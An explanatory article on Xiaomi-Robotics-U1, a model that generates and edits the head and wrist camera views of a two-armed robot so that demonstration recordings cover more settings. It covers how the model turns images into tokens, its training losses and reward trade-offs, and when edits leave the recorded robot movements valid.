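# Xiaomi-Robotics-U1: a model that generates and edits robot camera views for training

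## What Xiaomi released and the problem it addresses

Xiaomi-Robotics-U1 is an AI model that generates and edits the camera images of a two-armed robot. Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones, household appliances and cars, released it on 2 December 2026. The model has 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works on images from three cameras together, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist. Engineers use U1 to change the tablecloth, lighting or clutter in recordings before a robot learns a task from them. U1 does not control the robot. With these edits, a few hours of recording can cover many settings without anyone having to build them. In Xiaomi's own tests, training on edited recordings as well as the originals raised the average success rate in unfamiliar settings from 11.1% to 82.2%.

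### What the release contains

Xiaomi published the model's weights, training code, inference code and a technical report, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi opens robotics model that edits training scenes across multiple cameras* (2026). The weights are the final values of the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads them can use the model without repeating the training. The inference code runs the model, and the training code lets others train it further, for instance on images from a robot with differently placed cameras. The French site Goodtech also lists deployment code in *Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026).

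The published items that TechNode and Goodtech name don't include the large set of images Xiaomi used to train U1 or the edited demonstrations from its robot tests. *小米发布Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网科技, lists the project page, report, code repository and weights, but neither set of data. These accounts don't settle whether Xiaomi published the data separately. With the weights and code, another laboratory can edit its own recordings and test whether the edited versions help its own robot. To repeat Xiaomi's experiment, it would also need Xiaomi's recordings and their edited copies.

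The release is under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model, or build it into a commercial product, without paying Xiaomi or publishing their changes. Anyone who redistributes the material must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also lets users use any of the contributors' patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe, but a user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses that right. The material comes with no warranty, and the licence does not require a publisher to release training data.

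### How a robot learns from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a robot doing a task under human control. An operator steers the arms from a distance while a computer stores the camera images and arm movements many times a second. Engineers call the stored movement an action label. A robot model should learn to produce that movement when its cameras show the same images.

The model that controls a robot is called a policy. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which developers make by taking a model that already understands images and text and training it to produce movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes the whole procedure for Xiaomi's first model of this kind. The policy takes in the current camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot state, meaning the robot's own measurements of its body. (For U1, the robot state is the position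 and orientation of both hands and how far each gripper is open.) It outputs a short run of movements, which the robot carries out while the policy computes the next run. The system lines up images and measurements thirty times a second, so an hour of demonstration holds 108,000 moments, each with its images and its label.

During training, the policy predicts movements for a recorded moment, and the training program compares them with what the operator did. In the first stage of training Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the model predicts several candidate sequences of movements at once, because one scene often allows several good ones. An operator might pick up a cup by its left side or its right, and a policy that learned the average of the two would reach for the middle. The program therefore adds up the absolute differences between each candidate and the recorded sequence, and corrects only the closest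 candidate. Later stages train the model to turn random noise into movements step by step, still with the recorded movements as the target.

Nothing in this kind of training checks whether the cup ended up on the shelf. The policy's score depends only on how closely its movement matches the label paired with the images. Everything the policy can learn about the task therefore comes from these pairs, and a larger number of correct pairs can teach it more.

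The images come from three cameras because no single camera captures enough. A head camera shows the whole table, with both arms and the objects between them, but a hand tends to block that view when it closes on something, which is when small errors matter most. A wrist camera moves with the hand and shows the object up close, but little else. A robot with two arms needs one on each wrist, since one hand may be holding a bag open while the other reaches for an apple. *MV-UMI* (2025), a system for recording human demonstrations for robots to learn from, similarly combines wrist-mounted cameras with a camera that films the scene from outside.

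### Why a policy fails on another tablecloth

In one of Xiaomi's tests, a policy was trained to put fruit into a bag using one hour of real demonstrations. Xiaomi then changed the tablecloth, switched on coloured lights and scattered other objects on the table. The robot packed the fruit along with binder clips and a power bank, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *小米发布具身领域新模型* (2026).

The training data can explain this mistake. Suppose the table in the original recordings held only fruit and a bag. Then "put the fruit in the bag" and "put whatever is on the table in the bag" fit every recorded moment equally well, so training does not favour the first. The instruction mentions fruit, and a vision-language-action model has some knowledge of what fruit looks like, but it can match every label in such recordings without using that knowledge. Similarly, if the cloth and the lamp never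 change, a policy can rely on the exact colour of a patch of table to find the edge of an apple, which works until somebody changes the cloth.

In Xiaomi's tests, an unseen environment is a setting whose background, lighting or clutter did not appear in the real demonstrations. Researchers also call such a setting out of distribution. The task and the robot stay the same and mostly the appearance changes, so the necessary movements may hardly differ from the recorded ones.

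A policy can still perform well in a new setting. CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm carries out chains of five instructions, has four environments, and researchers can hold one out of training for the test. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 completed an average of 4.80 instructions per chain when its training included the test environment, and 4.75 when it trained only on the other three. Simulated scenes vary less than real kitchens do, and the model had already trained on many other robot recordings, so the result is limited evidence of how well policies handle new settings in general. Still, it fits the explanation above that a policy trained in several settings has less opportunity to depend on the peculiarities of one.

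### What it costs to record every setting

Recording demonstrations in more places would help, but the variations multiply. Five tablecloths, four kinds of lighting and three amounts of clutter make sixty combinations, so a single task that took one hour to record in one setting would take sixty hours to record in all of them. Someone would also have to arrange each combination. In *小米开源具身生成大模型U0，要给机器人批量“造数据”*, an article on U1's predecessor, 郑 describes how editing would save the work of rebuilding the scene, setting up the equipment and recording again. Some situations are also too rare or too dangerous to stage.

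Even without such variety, training data takes many hours to record. For Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the company collected 338 hours of remote-controlled recordings of a robot taking Lego apart and 400 hours of a robot folding towels. These two tasks alone add up to more than 18 forty-hour work weeks of recordings.

Companies have looked for cheaper ways to get recordings, but these also take a lot of human labour. 雷峰网's *给机器人造一座「数据工厂」，小米 Robotics-U0 如何破解具身智能最难的一道题？* describes factory workers in India who wear cameras on their heads while they assemble and sort goods, and Tesla staff who wear camera helmets and backpacks while they repeatedly pick up cups and wipe tables. Some data firms pay ordinary people to film themselves washing dishes. Xiaomi took a similar approach with its second robot policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which it trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world manipulation, mostly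 gathered without a robot. When it presented that policy, Xiaomi (2026) still described the scarcity of large, high-quality data as the main obstacle to the growth of robot models.

Even after a hundred thousand hours of general experience, a robot still needs demonstrations of the particular job. A company that wants its robot to bag fruit will normally record that robot bagging fruit in whatever room is available.

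### Changing the images and keeping the movements

U1 can add visual variety to demonstrations recorded in that one room. Each moment $t$ of a demonstration consists of three camera images $o_t$, the robot state $s_t$ and the recorded movement $a_t$. U1 turns the images $o_t$ into new images $o'_t$, which might show a checked tablecloth under a blue light, and leaves the robot state and movement unchanged. The policy then trains on both the original moments $(o_t, s_t, a_t)$ and the edited ones $(o'_t, s_t, a_t)$. If engineers make four edited versions of a one-hour recording, they get five hours of training material from one hour of paid operator time.

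For the fruit-packing robot, an edited copy of a recording can show a power bank on the table while the recorded arm goes past it to the apple, so the rule "put whatever is on the table in the bag" no longer fits the data.

This works only if the recorded movement is still correct for the edited images. 快科技 explains that U1 can replace the cloth, change the lights and add or remove clutter while preserving the robot's pose and the shape of the objects involved in the task, and Goodtech gives the same reason for the labels remaining valid. If an edit moved the apple a hand's width to the left, the label would still send the gripper to the old spot, and the policy would learn to close its fingers beside the apple. Adding a mug in the arm's path would teach the policy that it can reach through mugs. Engineers who want to keep a recording's labels therefore cannot freely apply all of U1's edits,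 which include transferring a scene's appearance and replacing, adding, removing or moving objects.

This is also why an ordinary image generator may not suit the job. Besides looking right, a training image has to match a movement that has already happened and two other images of the same instant. 辛 (2026), in *小米开源Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, writes of U1's predecessor that the result is useless for training if changing the background shifts the robot's arm, or if an object's position in one camera view contradicts its position in another. The technical report on that earlier model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* (2026), likewise requires generated images to fit the way the robot's joints move and the way its cameras are set up, however realistic they look.

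The method changes only what the policy sees, so it cannot teach a movement that nobody recorded. If the operator always took the fruit from the left half of the table, every edited copy shows fruit taken from the left half, and the robot is no better prepared for an apple on the far right. Editing can help when a policy has learned the movement but fails in an unfamiliar scene.

The basic idea predates Xiaomi's work. *ERMV* (2025) edited recordings from several cameras, used the enlarged dataset to retrain a policy for picking up and placing objects, and found that the policy handled change better. Xiaomi also does the editing before training, and the robot never runs U1 while it works. The model's size therefore increases the time and computing power needed for preparation but does not slow the robot's reactions.

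### Xiaomi's robotics models of 2026

In Xiaomi's series, models with a plain number control robots and models with a U generate images. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a policy with 4.7 billion parameters, came out on 12 February, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. The image model U0 followed on 15 July. Its report gives it 38 billion parameters, but Xiaomi's page for the model on the hosting site Hugging Face gives 34 billion. Xiaomi presented the policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1 a day later and made it open source in August, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). U1 came out in December, and for its robot tests Xiaomi trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on demonstrations edited by U1, as 杨 (2026) notes in *小米发布具身领域模型 Xiaomi-Robotics-U1*.

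## How one model reads and writes both text and images

U1 is an autoregressive model, which means it produces a sequence of tokens by predicting each one from those before it. Chatbots write text this way, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For a model to produce images the same way, a program must first turn each image into a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small patch.

Goodtech reports that Xiaomi started U1 from the weights of Emu3.5, a general model for text and images that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in October 2025. A model that starts from another's weights normally keeps that model's layers and vocabulary, so Emu3.5's published design is a good guide to U1's.

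### From pixels to tokens

*Emu3.5* (2025) describes a separate network of 455 million parameters, called a tokenizer, that does the conversion. It shrinks an image sixteenfold in each direction, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 positions, or 1,024 in all.

Each position roughly corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The tokenizer computes 256 numbers that describe the patch, compares them with a fixed codebook of 131,072 such descriptions, and keeps only the index of the closest match. If that is entry 90,412, the patch becomes token 90,412. The tokenizer learned the codebook as it was trained to rebuild a large and varied set of images from their tokens.

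Converting an image into tokens loses a lot of information. Each token has 131,072 (2 to the power of 17) possible values, so it carries 17 bits, while the 256 pixels of a patch, with three colour values of 8 bits each, take up 6,144 bits. The tokens of a whole 512 by 512 image fit into about two kilobytes, some 360 times less than the raw pixels. Large shapes survive this well, but the exact outline of an earbud a few pixels wide may not, because the earbud shares its token with whatever lies around it.

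### One sequence for words and patches

Emu3.5 has a single vocabulary of 282,926 tokens, which combines 151,854 text tokens from Alibaba's Qwen models with the 131,072 visual tokens. A program reads the grid of visual tokens from left to right and top to bottom, and places them in the sequence after the text.

A few extra tokens mark where an image begins, how large it is and where each row ends. *ScanAR* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Xiaomi paper on generating images faster by predicting whole rows at once, reports 31 end-of-row tokens for a 512 by 512 image. With the 1,024 visual tokens, that makes 1,055 predictions per image when a model predicts one token at a time. Emu3.5 can handle 32,768 tokens at a time, enough for 31 such images with no text.

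In an editing task, the sequence starts with the instruction and the tokens of the original images, and the model then writes the tokens of the new images. The model turns each token into a list of 5,120 numbers and passes it through 64 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the model use information from any earlier position in the sequence. When it generates a patch of the new image, it can therefore use the word "blue" in the instruction, the matching patch of the original and the new patches above it. After the last layer, the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability. The program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Because the pick is partly random, one instruction can produce several different edits.

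### The next-token objective

*Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* writes the probability of a whole output as a product of such predictions:

$$P(\mathcal{Y}\mid\mathcal{C})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,\mathcal{C})$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the context, meaning the instruction and any input images, and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the output, a sequence of $T$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the output tokens before it. (In this formula $t$ counts positions in a sequence, not moments in a recording.)

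Training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make the correct outputs in the training data more probable. In practice the training program minimises a loss, the average of the negative logarithms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,\mathcal{C})$$

If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the sum. A probability of 1% adds 4.6, and spreading probability equally across all the visual tokens adds 11.8. The same formula applies to words and image patches, so a single model can learn both without a separate part for generating images.

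During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. When it generates an image, it relies instead on the earlier tokens it generated itself, and it never revises them. If it puts the edge of a table slightly too high in the first rows, every later row has to fit that edge.

The loss also weights all patches equally. A cup that fills six of the 1,024 patches accounts for about 0.6% of the image's loss, so a model can score well on average and still draw the cup badly. Dozens of tokens might give equally convincing wood grain, but only the one in the recording counts as correct. The loss measures how well the output matches a particular picture, which is a rather indirect measure of whether an edit followed the request.

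### From tokens back to pixels

The second half of the tokenizer, the decoder, reverses the conversion. It looks up each token's 256 numbers in the codebook, arranges them in the 32 by 32 grid and enlarges the grid step by step into 512 by 512 pixels.

Emu3.5 also has an optional second decoder, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the tokens. It produces images at twice the resolution, with clearer lettering and faces. The team cut the number of steps from 50 to 4, which made the decoder about ten times faster. Both decoders receive the same tokens, so the extra sharpness comes from what this one learned about how lettering and faces usually look. That is fine for an illustration, but in a robot's training image, a sharp edge in slightly the wrong place may be worse than a blurred one. Neither Goodtech nor 凤凰网科技 specifies which decoder U1 uses.

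When an autoregressive model edits an image, it writes the entire image again, token by token, including the parts that should stay the same. Ordinary photo software leaves the pixels outside a selected area unchanged. If the instruction concerns only the tablecloth, the model still has to redraw the gripper and the apple. The demonstration's action labels stay correct only if the model keeps both objects in the same place and the same shape.

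### What Emu3.5 learned from video

Most of Emu3.5's training data came from internet video. The team gathered about 63 million videos averaging 6.5 minutes each, or roughly 790 years of footage. Software split the videos into scenes and took still frames, about one every four seconds on average, while a speech recognition model transcribed the speech with timestamps. The training sequences alternate between frames and transcribed speech in their original order. In a cooking video, the words "now fold in the egg whites" would appear next to frames of someone doing it.

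To predict the next frame of such a video, a model has to carry over the bowl, the counter and the cook's sleeves, and change only what the action changed. Image editing requires nearly the same skill. This may partly explain why a model trained on video makes a good starting point for a robot image editor, although Xiaomi does not seem to have compared it with one trained on single images.

The rest of the data consisted of captioned images, examples of images made from other images, and plain text. The team trained Emu3.5 on about 13 trillion tokens in two stages. The second stage used better material, more varied resolutions and more detailed annotations. The team then trained the model on examples of specific tasks, and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own outputs and learns from their scores. The team reports that the resulting model edits images about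 as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a leading model of 2025.

### U0 and the danger of forgetting

U0 was Xiaomi's first attempt to adapt this general model for robots. Xiaomi continued Emu3.5's training with 9.5 million samples that train the model to produce an image directly from an input (56.4 billion tokens) and 2.6 million video clips (49.6 billion tokens). Together, these amount to less than 1% of what Emu3.5 had already been trained on. Most of what U0 learned about how kitchens, fabrics and lamps look must therefore come from Emu3.5's earlier training.

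The U0 team argued against using only robot recordings for this second round because robot datasets are small, repetitive and much less varied than images from the internet. The worry makes sense because all of a model's skills share the same parameters, and the loss is computed only on the current data. If those data show only laboratory tables, nothing in the loss prevents the model from losing its ability to depict marble counters and candlelight, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It would be especially damaging for a data generator, since engineers want the model precisely for the settings that robot recordings lack.

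Xiaomi's training data therefore kept ordinary image generation and editing alongside the robot tasks. The robot images came from public collections such as Open X-Embodiment, from Xiaomi's own recordings and from simulators. Xiaomi added driving scenes, video games, footage from cameras that people wore while walking, and 3D scans of rooms. The scans are useful because they show one place from many known positions, and a model with three cameras has to learn how such views relate. Xiaomi also removed blurred frames, thinned out near-identical demonstrations and gave extra weight to rare objects and to the moments when a gripper grasps or lets go.

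The U0 team tested the finished model on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether generated images contain the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. U0 scored 0.74, against 0.87 for Alibaba's Qwen-Image, and the team concluded that U0 had kept its general abilities. But testing that claim requires comparing U0 with Emu3.5, the model it came from, rather than with Qwen-Image. Qu and colleagues report GenEval scores for Emu3.5's image version.

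| GenEval category | Emu3.5, image version | U0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Colours | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Counting | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Position | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Overall | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The two teams may have used different resolutions or settings, so small gaps mean little. Still, U0 seems to have lost some of its earlier ability, though far from all of it. It draws single objects as well as before but is noticeably worse at putting them in the right place and giving each its own colour. The team compared U0 with other developers' models, not with a copy trained on robot images alone, so it is hard to say how much worse U0 would have been without the general images.

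### Why U0 has two sizes

Xiaomi's publications give different parameter counts for U0. Xiaomi Robotics' project page, *Unified Embodied Synthesis with World Foundation Models*, gives 38 billion, while Qu and colleagues, who also work at Xiaomi, give 34 billion. In July 2026, the Hugging Face page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* listed 38 billion in its description and 34 billion in the automatic count of the stored weights. By September, Xiaomi had changed the description to 34 billion.

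The architecture shows that the basic model has about 34 billion parameters. According to Qu and colleagues, U0 has 64 layers and a hidden size of 5,120 (the length of the list of numbers for each token). Each layer has 64 attention heads, which compute different relations between tokens in parallel, and a block that widens the list to 25,600 numbers and narrows it again. Emu3.5 has the same dimensions, and its developers report 34.1 billion parameters. Of these, 31.2 billion are in the layers. The other 2.9 billion are in two tables, one for reading tokens and one for scoring the next token, which each hold 5,120 numbers for every one of the 282,926 vocabulary entries.

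The other 4 billion parameters probably come from the fast version of U0, to which Xiaomi added a second prediction head so that it could generate several tokens at once. The new head predicts a patch from the one above it, while the original head predicts from the one on the left. The U0 report does not give the new head's size. At about half a billion parameters per layer, eight extra layers would bring the total to 38 billion, and eight layers is a plausible size for such a head. This explanation is a guess, but the basic U0 clearly has 34 billion parameters.

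### How Xiaomi trained U1

Goodtech names Emu3.5 as the starting point for U1, and U1's size is consistent with that. If this is correct, Xiaomi trained both U0 and U1 from Emu3.5 rather than building U1 from U0, which had already learned about robots. U1 would therefore not contain U0's weights.

Neither Goodtech nor 凤凰网科技 describes U1's training images, so it is unclear whether Xiaomi reused U0's collection. Xiaomi had good reason to reuse it, because it already contained robot recordings from several cameras, and such recordings are expensive to replace.

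One possible reason for going back to Emu3.5 is that U0 had learned a different way to change the look of a recorded scene. U0 starts from depth maps, grey images that show only how far away each surface is, and paints a new scene over them. The U0 report says that this can cause errors and gives little control over textures, and it proposes editing the camera images directly as future work, which U1 does. According to 凤凰网科技, U1's two main tasks are to generate three camera images from the robot state and a description of the scene, and to edit three existing images according to an instruction.

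Recordings supply correct answers for the first task, because each moment comes with the robot state and the three real images. Correct answers for the second task are harder to get. For example, 快科技 quotes an instruction to move a carton forward by 7 centimetres. To train on it with the next-token loss, Xiaomi would need three photographs of the same instant with the carton 7 centimetres further forward and the arms in exactly the same pose. Hardly anyone has such before-and-after pairs. A developer can stage some, render them in a simulator or generate them with another model, but each method has its own flaws, which a model trained with this loss learns to copy.

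Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because it needs only a way to score an edit, not a correct answer to compare it with. According to 凤凰网科技, Xiaomi used it to improve how well U1's edits follow the instruction, preserve the rest of the original, and agree across the three views. The article does not give the scoring formula, the relative weights of the three goals, or the algorithm.

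A common version of the method works as follows. The model produces several edits for one instruction, say $\mathcal{Y}_1$ to $\mathcal{Y}_G$, and the training program gives each a score, or reward, $R_i$. It then subtracts the average reward $\bar{R}$ of the group and moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(R_i-\bar{R}\right)\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\mathcal{Y}_i\mid\mathcal{C})$$

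$\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of that edit fastest. Edits that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If four edits score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so the update for the best one has a weight of 0.3. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

Unlike the next-token loss, this reward can reflect the quality of the whole picture. A cup in the wrong place can ruin the score even though it covers only six patches. But the signal is very coarse. Three views of 512 by 512 pixels contain 3,072 visual tokens, and in this simple form they all receive the same reward, including the thousands that had nothing to do with the mistake. It takes many attempts to reveal which choices mattered. Each attempt requires generating three complete images, so this stage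 takes a lot of computing time if the generator is slow.

### When the rewards conflict

The three goals conflict. For example, if U1 returned the original images unchanged, it would preserve the scene perfectly, and the three views would agree perfectly because they are real photographs of one moment. But it would score zero for following the instruction.

Suppose the reward is the average of three scores between 0 and 1. An unchanged copy of the input gets (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. An attempt that moves the carton almost correctly (0.9), but smudges part of the table (0.6) and puts the carton in a slightly different place in one wrist view (0.4), gets 0.63. Training on this reward would teach the model to leave the carton where it was. These numbers are invented, and Xiaomi may well have chosen a reward that avoids this problem, but anyone who combines such scores has to deal with it.

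Multiplying the scores instead would help, because the copy would get zero and the real attempt 0.22. But any edit that fails completely on one criterion would also get zero, however good it is otherwise. Early in training, this could happen to nearly every attempt at a difficult instruction, and the model learns nothing from a group of edits that all score zero. Giving more weight to the instruction score instead may lead the model to repaint half the table to make the change more obvious.

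It is hard even to score how well an edit preserves the scene. Moving the carton forward uncovers a strip of table that the camera never recorded, hides something else and shifts the carton's shadow. 快科技 points out that the carton's size and what it covers must also change to suit each camera's angle. A score that counted changed pixels would penalise all of these changes, although the instruction requires them. Coloured light makes the problem worse, because a correct edit changes almost every pixel. The score then has to compare shapes and positions and ignore colour, whereas a moved carton should keep its colour.

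A model rewarded too strongly for consistency between views could drift towards generating plain surfaces, because they are easier to keep consistent. Every stripe on a patterned cloth has to run in the right direction in all three images, while a plain grey cloth has almost no detail to match. This drift would defeat the purpose of making varied training images.

For robot training, accidentally moving an object is worse than failing to make an edit. A failed tablecloth change only wastes some computing time on a copy of an image the engineers already had. But if U1 changes the cloth and also shifts the apple by two centimetres, the policy learns to miss the apple. An editor meant only for this job should therefore put preservation first, even if it sometimes changes too little. U1 is also supposed to move cartons on request, so Xiaomi could not favour preservation too strongly.

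## Generating and editing three camera views together

Of U1's two tasks, generating three camera images and editing three recorded ones, only editing can reuse the movements of an existing demonstration.

### Generating views from a robot state

To generate views, engineers give U1 a robot state and a description of the scene, such as "a wooden kitchen table with two apples and an open paper bag, in evening light". The model returns what the head camera and the two wrist cameras would show at the start of a task. The state is a short list of numbers. Each arm needs three for the hand's position, at least three for its orientation and one for the gripper opening, so two arms need at least fourteen.

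These numbers determine where the hands must appear. In a simple model of a camera, a point that lies $X$ metres to the side of the camera's line of sight and $Z$ metres in front of the camera appears

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

pixels from the centre of the image, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Suppose a head camera with a focal length of 400 pixels looks straight down at a table 80 centimetres away. A hand resting on the table 20 centimetres to the right of the centre then appears 100 pixels to the right of the middle of the image. A picture that shows it 60 pixels to the right belongs to a different robot state.

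A wrist camera moves with the hand, so the state determines its view in another way. If $T_{\text{hand}}$ describes the position and orientation of the hand, and $T_{\text{mount}}$ the fixed offset from the hand to its camera, then the camera's own position and orientation are

$$T_{\text{camera}} = T_{\text{hand}}\,T_{\text{mount}}$$

The gripper's fingers therefore always appear in the same part of the wrist image, and only the gap between them changes. The rest of the image depends on the hand's position and angle. If the hand rises, the apple looks smaller, and if the hand turns clockwise, the table turns anticlockwise in the image. When the two hands work close together, each appears in the other's camera, so a single wrist view can depend on the state of both arms.

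The state does not fully determine the images. An arm with seven joints can keep its hand still while its elbow swings to the side, so the same state can match many different images of the upper arm. An arm with six joints, like those Xiaomi used to test U0, can usually match a given state in only a few positions. The inputs that 凤凰网科技 lists for U1 also omit the cameras' positions and lenses. U1 presumably learned these from its training images, so without further training it might generate the wrong views for a robot whose cameras are mounted elsewhere.

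U0 could already generate three views from text prompts that named a type of robot arm. *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* shows results for four types, including realistic images of the AGIBOT G2, which appeared in the training data only in simulation. U0's prompts did not specify the arm's pose, but U1's extra input lets engineers choose it.

A generated scene is only a starting image, with no movements attached. If engineers generated new images for every state in a real demonstration, the hands would be in the right places, but the apple probably would not, because a phrase like "an apple to the left of the bag" does not fix its position to the centimetre. The recorded movement would then close the gripper where there was no apple. Editing avoids this problem because the original images already show exactly where the apple was.

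### Editing three views with one instruction

According to 杨's report on Xiaomi's announcement, a user can edit the head view and both wrist views at once with one sentence, without marking the object in each view.

One instruction can require a different change in each camera view. Suppose the instruction is to move a carton forward by 7 centimetres, and all three cameras have a focal length of 400 pixels. In the view from a head camera 80 centimetres above the carton, the carton shifts by 35 pixels, or about two patches. In the view from a wrist camera 20 centimetres to the side, it shifts by 140 pixels, more than a quarter of the image's width. If the other wrist camera is 20 centimetres behind the carton and faces the direction of the move, the carton stays near the middle of the image but shrinks to about three quarters of its former size.

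To get these amounts right, the model must estimate scale. A small carton nearby and a large one far away can look the same in a single image. 凤凰网科技 mentions only the camera images and the instruction as inputs for editing, not the robot state, so U1 would have to estimate distances from things of familiar size, such as the gripper, and from differences between the views.

An ordinary image editor that worked on each view separately would fail at an even simpler request. Many different cloths fit the words "a checked tablecloth", so the editor might paint a red one in the head view and a blue one in the wrist views. An autoregressive model can avoid this by generating all three images in one sequence. After it finishes the head view, it can use the colour and spacing of those checks to generate the wrist views. The three originals and three edits take up about 6,300 tokens if each image is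 512 by 512 pixels.

This mechanism makes the views agree, but they can all be wrong. If the model misplaces the carton by 10 centimetres in the first view it generates, it can best match that view by repeating the mistake in the other two. Neither 凤凰网科技 nor 快科技 gives the order in which U1 generates the views. Starting with the head view would make sense because it shows the whole table, but it also shows small objects in the least detail.

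### The five operations and the old labels

U1 supports five kinds of edit. Appearance transfer changes colour, material or lighting, and the other four replace, add, remove or move an object. These categories can overlap, since a new tablecloth could count as a change of material or as a replacement.

Whether the old action labels are still valid after an edit depends less on the kind of edit than on the objects it affects. The labels are still valid if the original operator, given the same instruction and the edited scene, could sensibly have made exactly the same movements.

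| Operation | Example | Labels stay valid if | Labels become wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance transfer | Turn white light blue | Every object keeps its shape and place | The instruction asks for the red cup and the edit makes that cup green |
| Replacement | Swap a mug at the back of the table for a vase | The vase stays clear of the arms | A grape replaces the apple that the robot grasps |
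| Addition | Put a power bank near the edge of the table | It lies outside the path of both arms | It blocks the path, or the instruction also applies to it |
| Removal | Take away a binder clip | The robot never uses the clip | The edit removes the apple or the bag |
| Moving an object | Push a carton 7 centimetres forward | The carton plays no part in the task and ends up out of the way | The carton is what the robot is about to pick up |

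Replacing the object to be grasped can fail even if the new object is in exactly the same place. When a gripper closes on an apple 7 centimetres wide, the recording shows its fingers stopping 7 centimetres apart. If the edit replaces the apple with a grape 2 centimetres wide, the images show the fingers stopping short of the grape on both sides, and the policy learns to lift a grape without touching it. A pear as wide as the apple might work, but only if the robot grips it at a similar height.

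An added object can also make a label wrong without blocking the arm. For example, an edit might put an orange in a free corner of the table when the instruction is to put the fruit in the bag. The recorded arm packs the apples and leaves the orange, so the policy would learn that oranges do not count as fruit, or that it may stop before all the fruit is packed. If the edit added a power bank instead, the policy would correctly learn to leave it on the table.

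Removing clutter is safer, but it can leave movements without a visible reason. If the operator steered the arm around a mug that the edit removes, the arm still makes the detour. The robot would complete the task anyway, perhaps a little more slowly.

An edit that moves the apple itself always makes the labels wrong. Such images could train a policy only if someone also recorded or calculated new movements to match them.

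An edit also has to work for the entire recording. An added mug may be clear of both arms while the robot picks up the first apple but in the way when it reaches for the third. Engineers could prevent this, because the robot state records where both hands went. They could mark these paths in the head view and add clutter only outside them, with some margin for the forearms. Neither Goodtech nor 快科技 describes how Xiaomi chose where to put the clutter in its robot tests.

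### One moment of the fruit-packing task

At one moment in the fruit-packing demonstration, the left hand holds the bag open while the right gripper closes on an apple. Engineers might want to replace the plain white tablecloth with a blue-and-white checked one and put a power bank near the right edge of the table. They could ask for both changes at once or run the model once for each. Separate runs keep each instruction simple, but the model redraws every image twice, and each redraw can blur or shift something.

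In the head view, both arms must keep their outlines, and the apple, the bag and the table edges must stay where they are. The right hand must still cover the same part of the apple. The new cloth should continue behind the arms and under the bag, and the arms' shadows should fall across its checks in the same positions as before.

The right wrist camera shows the two fingers with the apple between them. The edit must preserve the gap between the fingers and the distance from each fingertip to the apple's skin. The checks on the new cloth appear much larger than in the head view. With the example cameras, a check 4 centimetres wide covers 20 pixels in the head view and 80 in a wrist view from 20 centimetres away. The lines of the pattern also run at an angle that depends on how the hand is turned. The power bank is probably outside this camera's view, and if so, U1 must leave it out.

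In the left wrist view, the rim of the bag must stay between the fingers, with the same folds and opening. If the bag is thin plastic, the checked pattern should show faintly through it. The power bank belongs in this picture only if the left camera points toward it.

A red apple reflects little blue light, so it looks almost black under a strong blue lamp. An editor that simulates this lighting must darken the apple in all three views while keeping its outline and position fixed. Leaving the apple bright red would preserve the original well but prepare the robot badly for the dark apple it will see under a real blue lamp.

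If all this succeeds, the recorded movement, which closes the right gripper a little further, fits the edited images as well as it fits the originals.

### From one moment to a whole demonstration

At Xiaomi-Robotics-0's rate of thirty sets of images a second, the next set comes 33 milliseconds later. By then the right hand has moved a few millimetres, and the checked pattern in its camera view has to shift by a matching amount. But U1 chooses its tokens partly at random, so if it edits the next set separately, the checks may come out wider or the power bank may get rounded corners.

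None of 快科技, 凤凰网科技, Goodtech, 杨 or U0's report explains how Xiaomi extended its edits to whole demonstrations and kept them stable over time. U0's report shows edited images from selected moments of a recording and mentions about 40 hours of altered recordings per task, but it describes no step that keeps an edited detail, such as a tablecloth, the same from one moment to the next.

Flicker may do little harm to a policy that takes in only the current images, because it learns from each moment separately and cannot detect that the cloth has changed. Varying the checks might even stop it from relying on a particular pattern. A policy that also takes in earlier images would be trained on tablecloths that change thirty times a second. An apple that jumps about is a problem for both kinds of policy, because each jump means its position no longer matches the recorded movement. These errors may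 partly cancel out over many moments if the jumps go in random directions, but they won't if the apple always shifts the same way.

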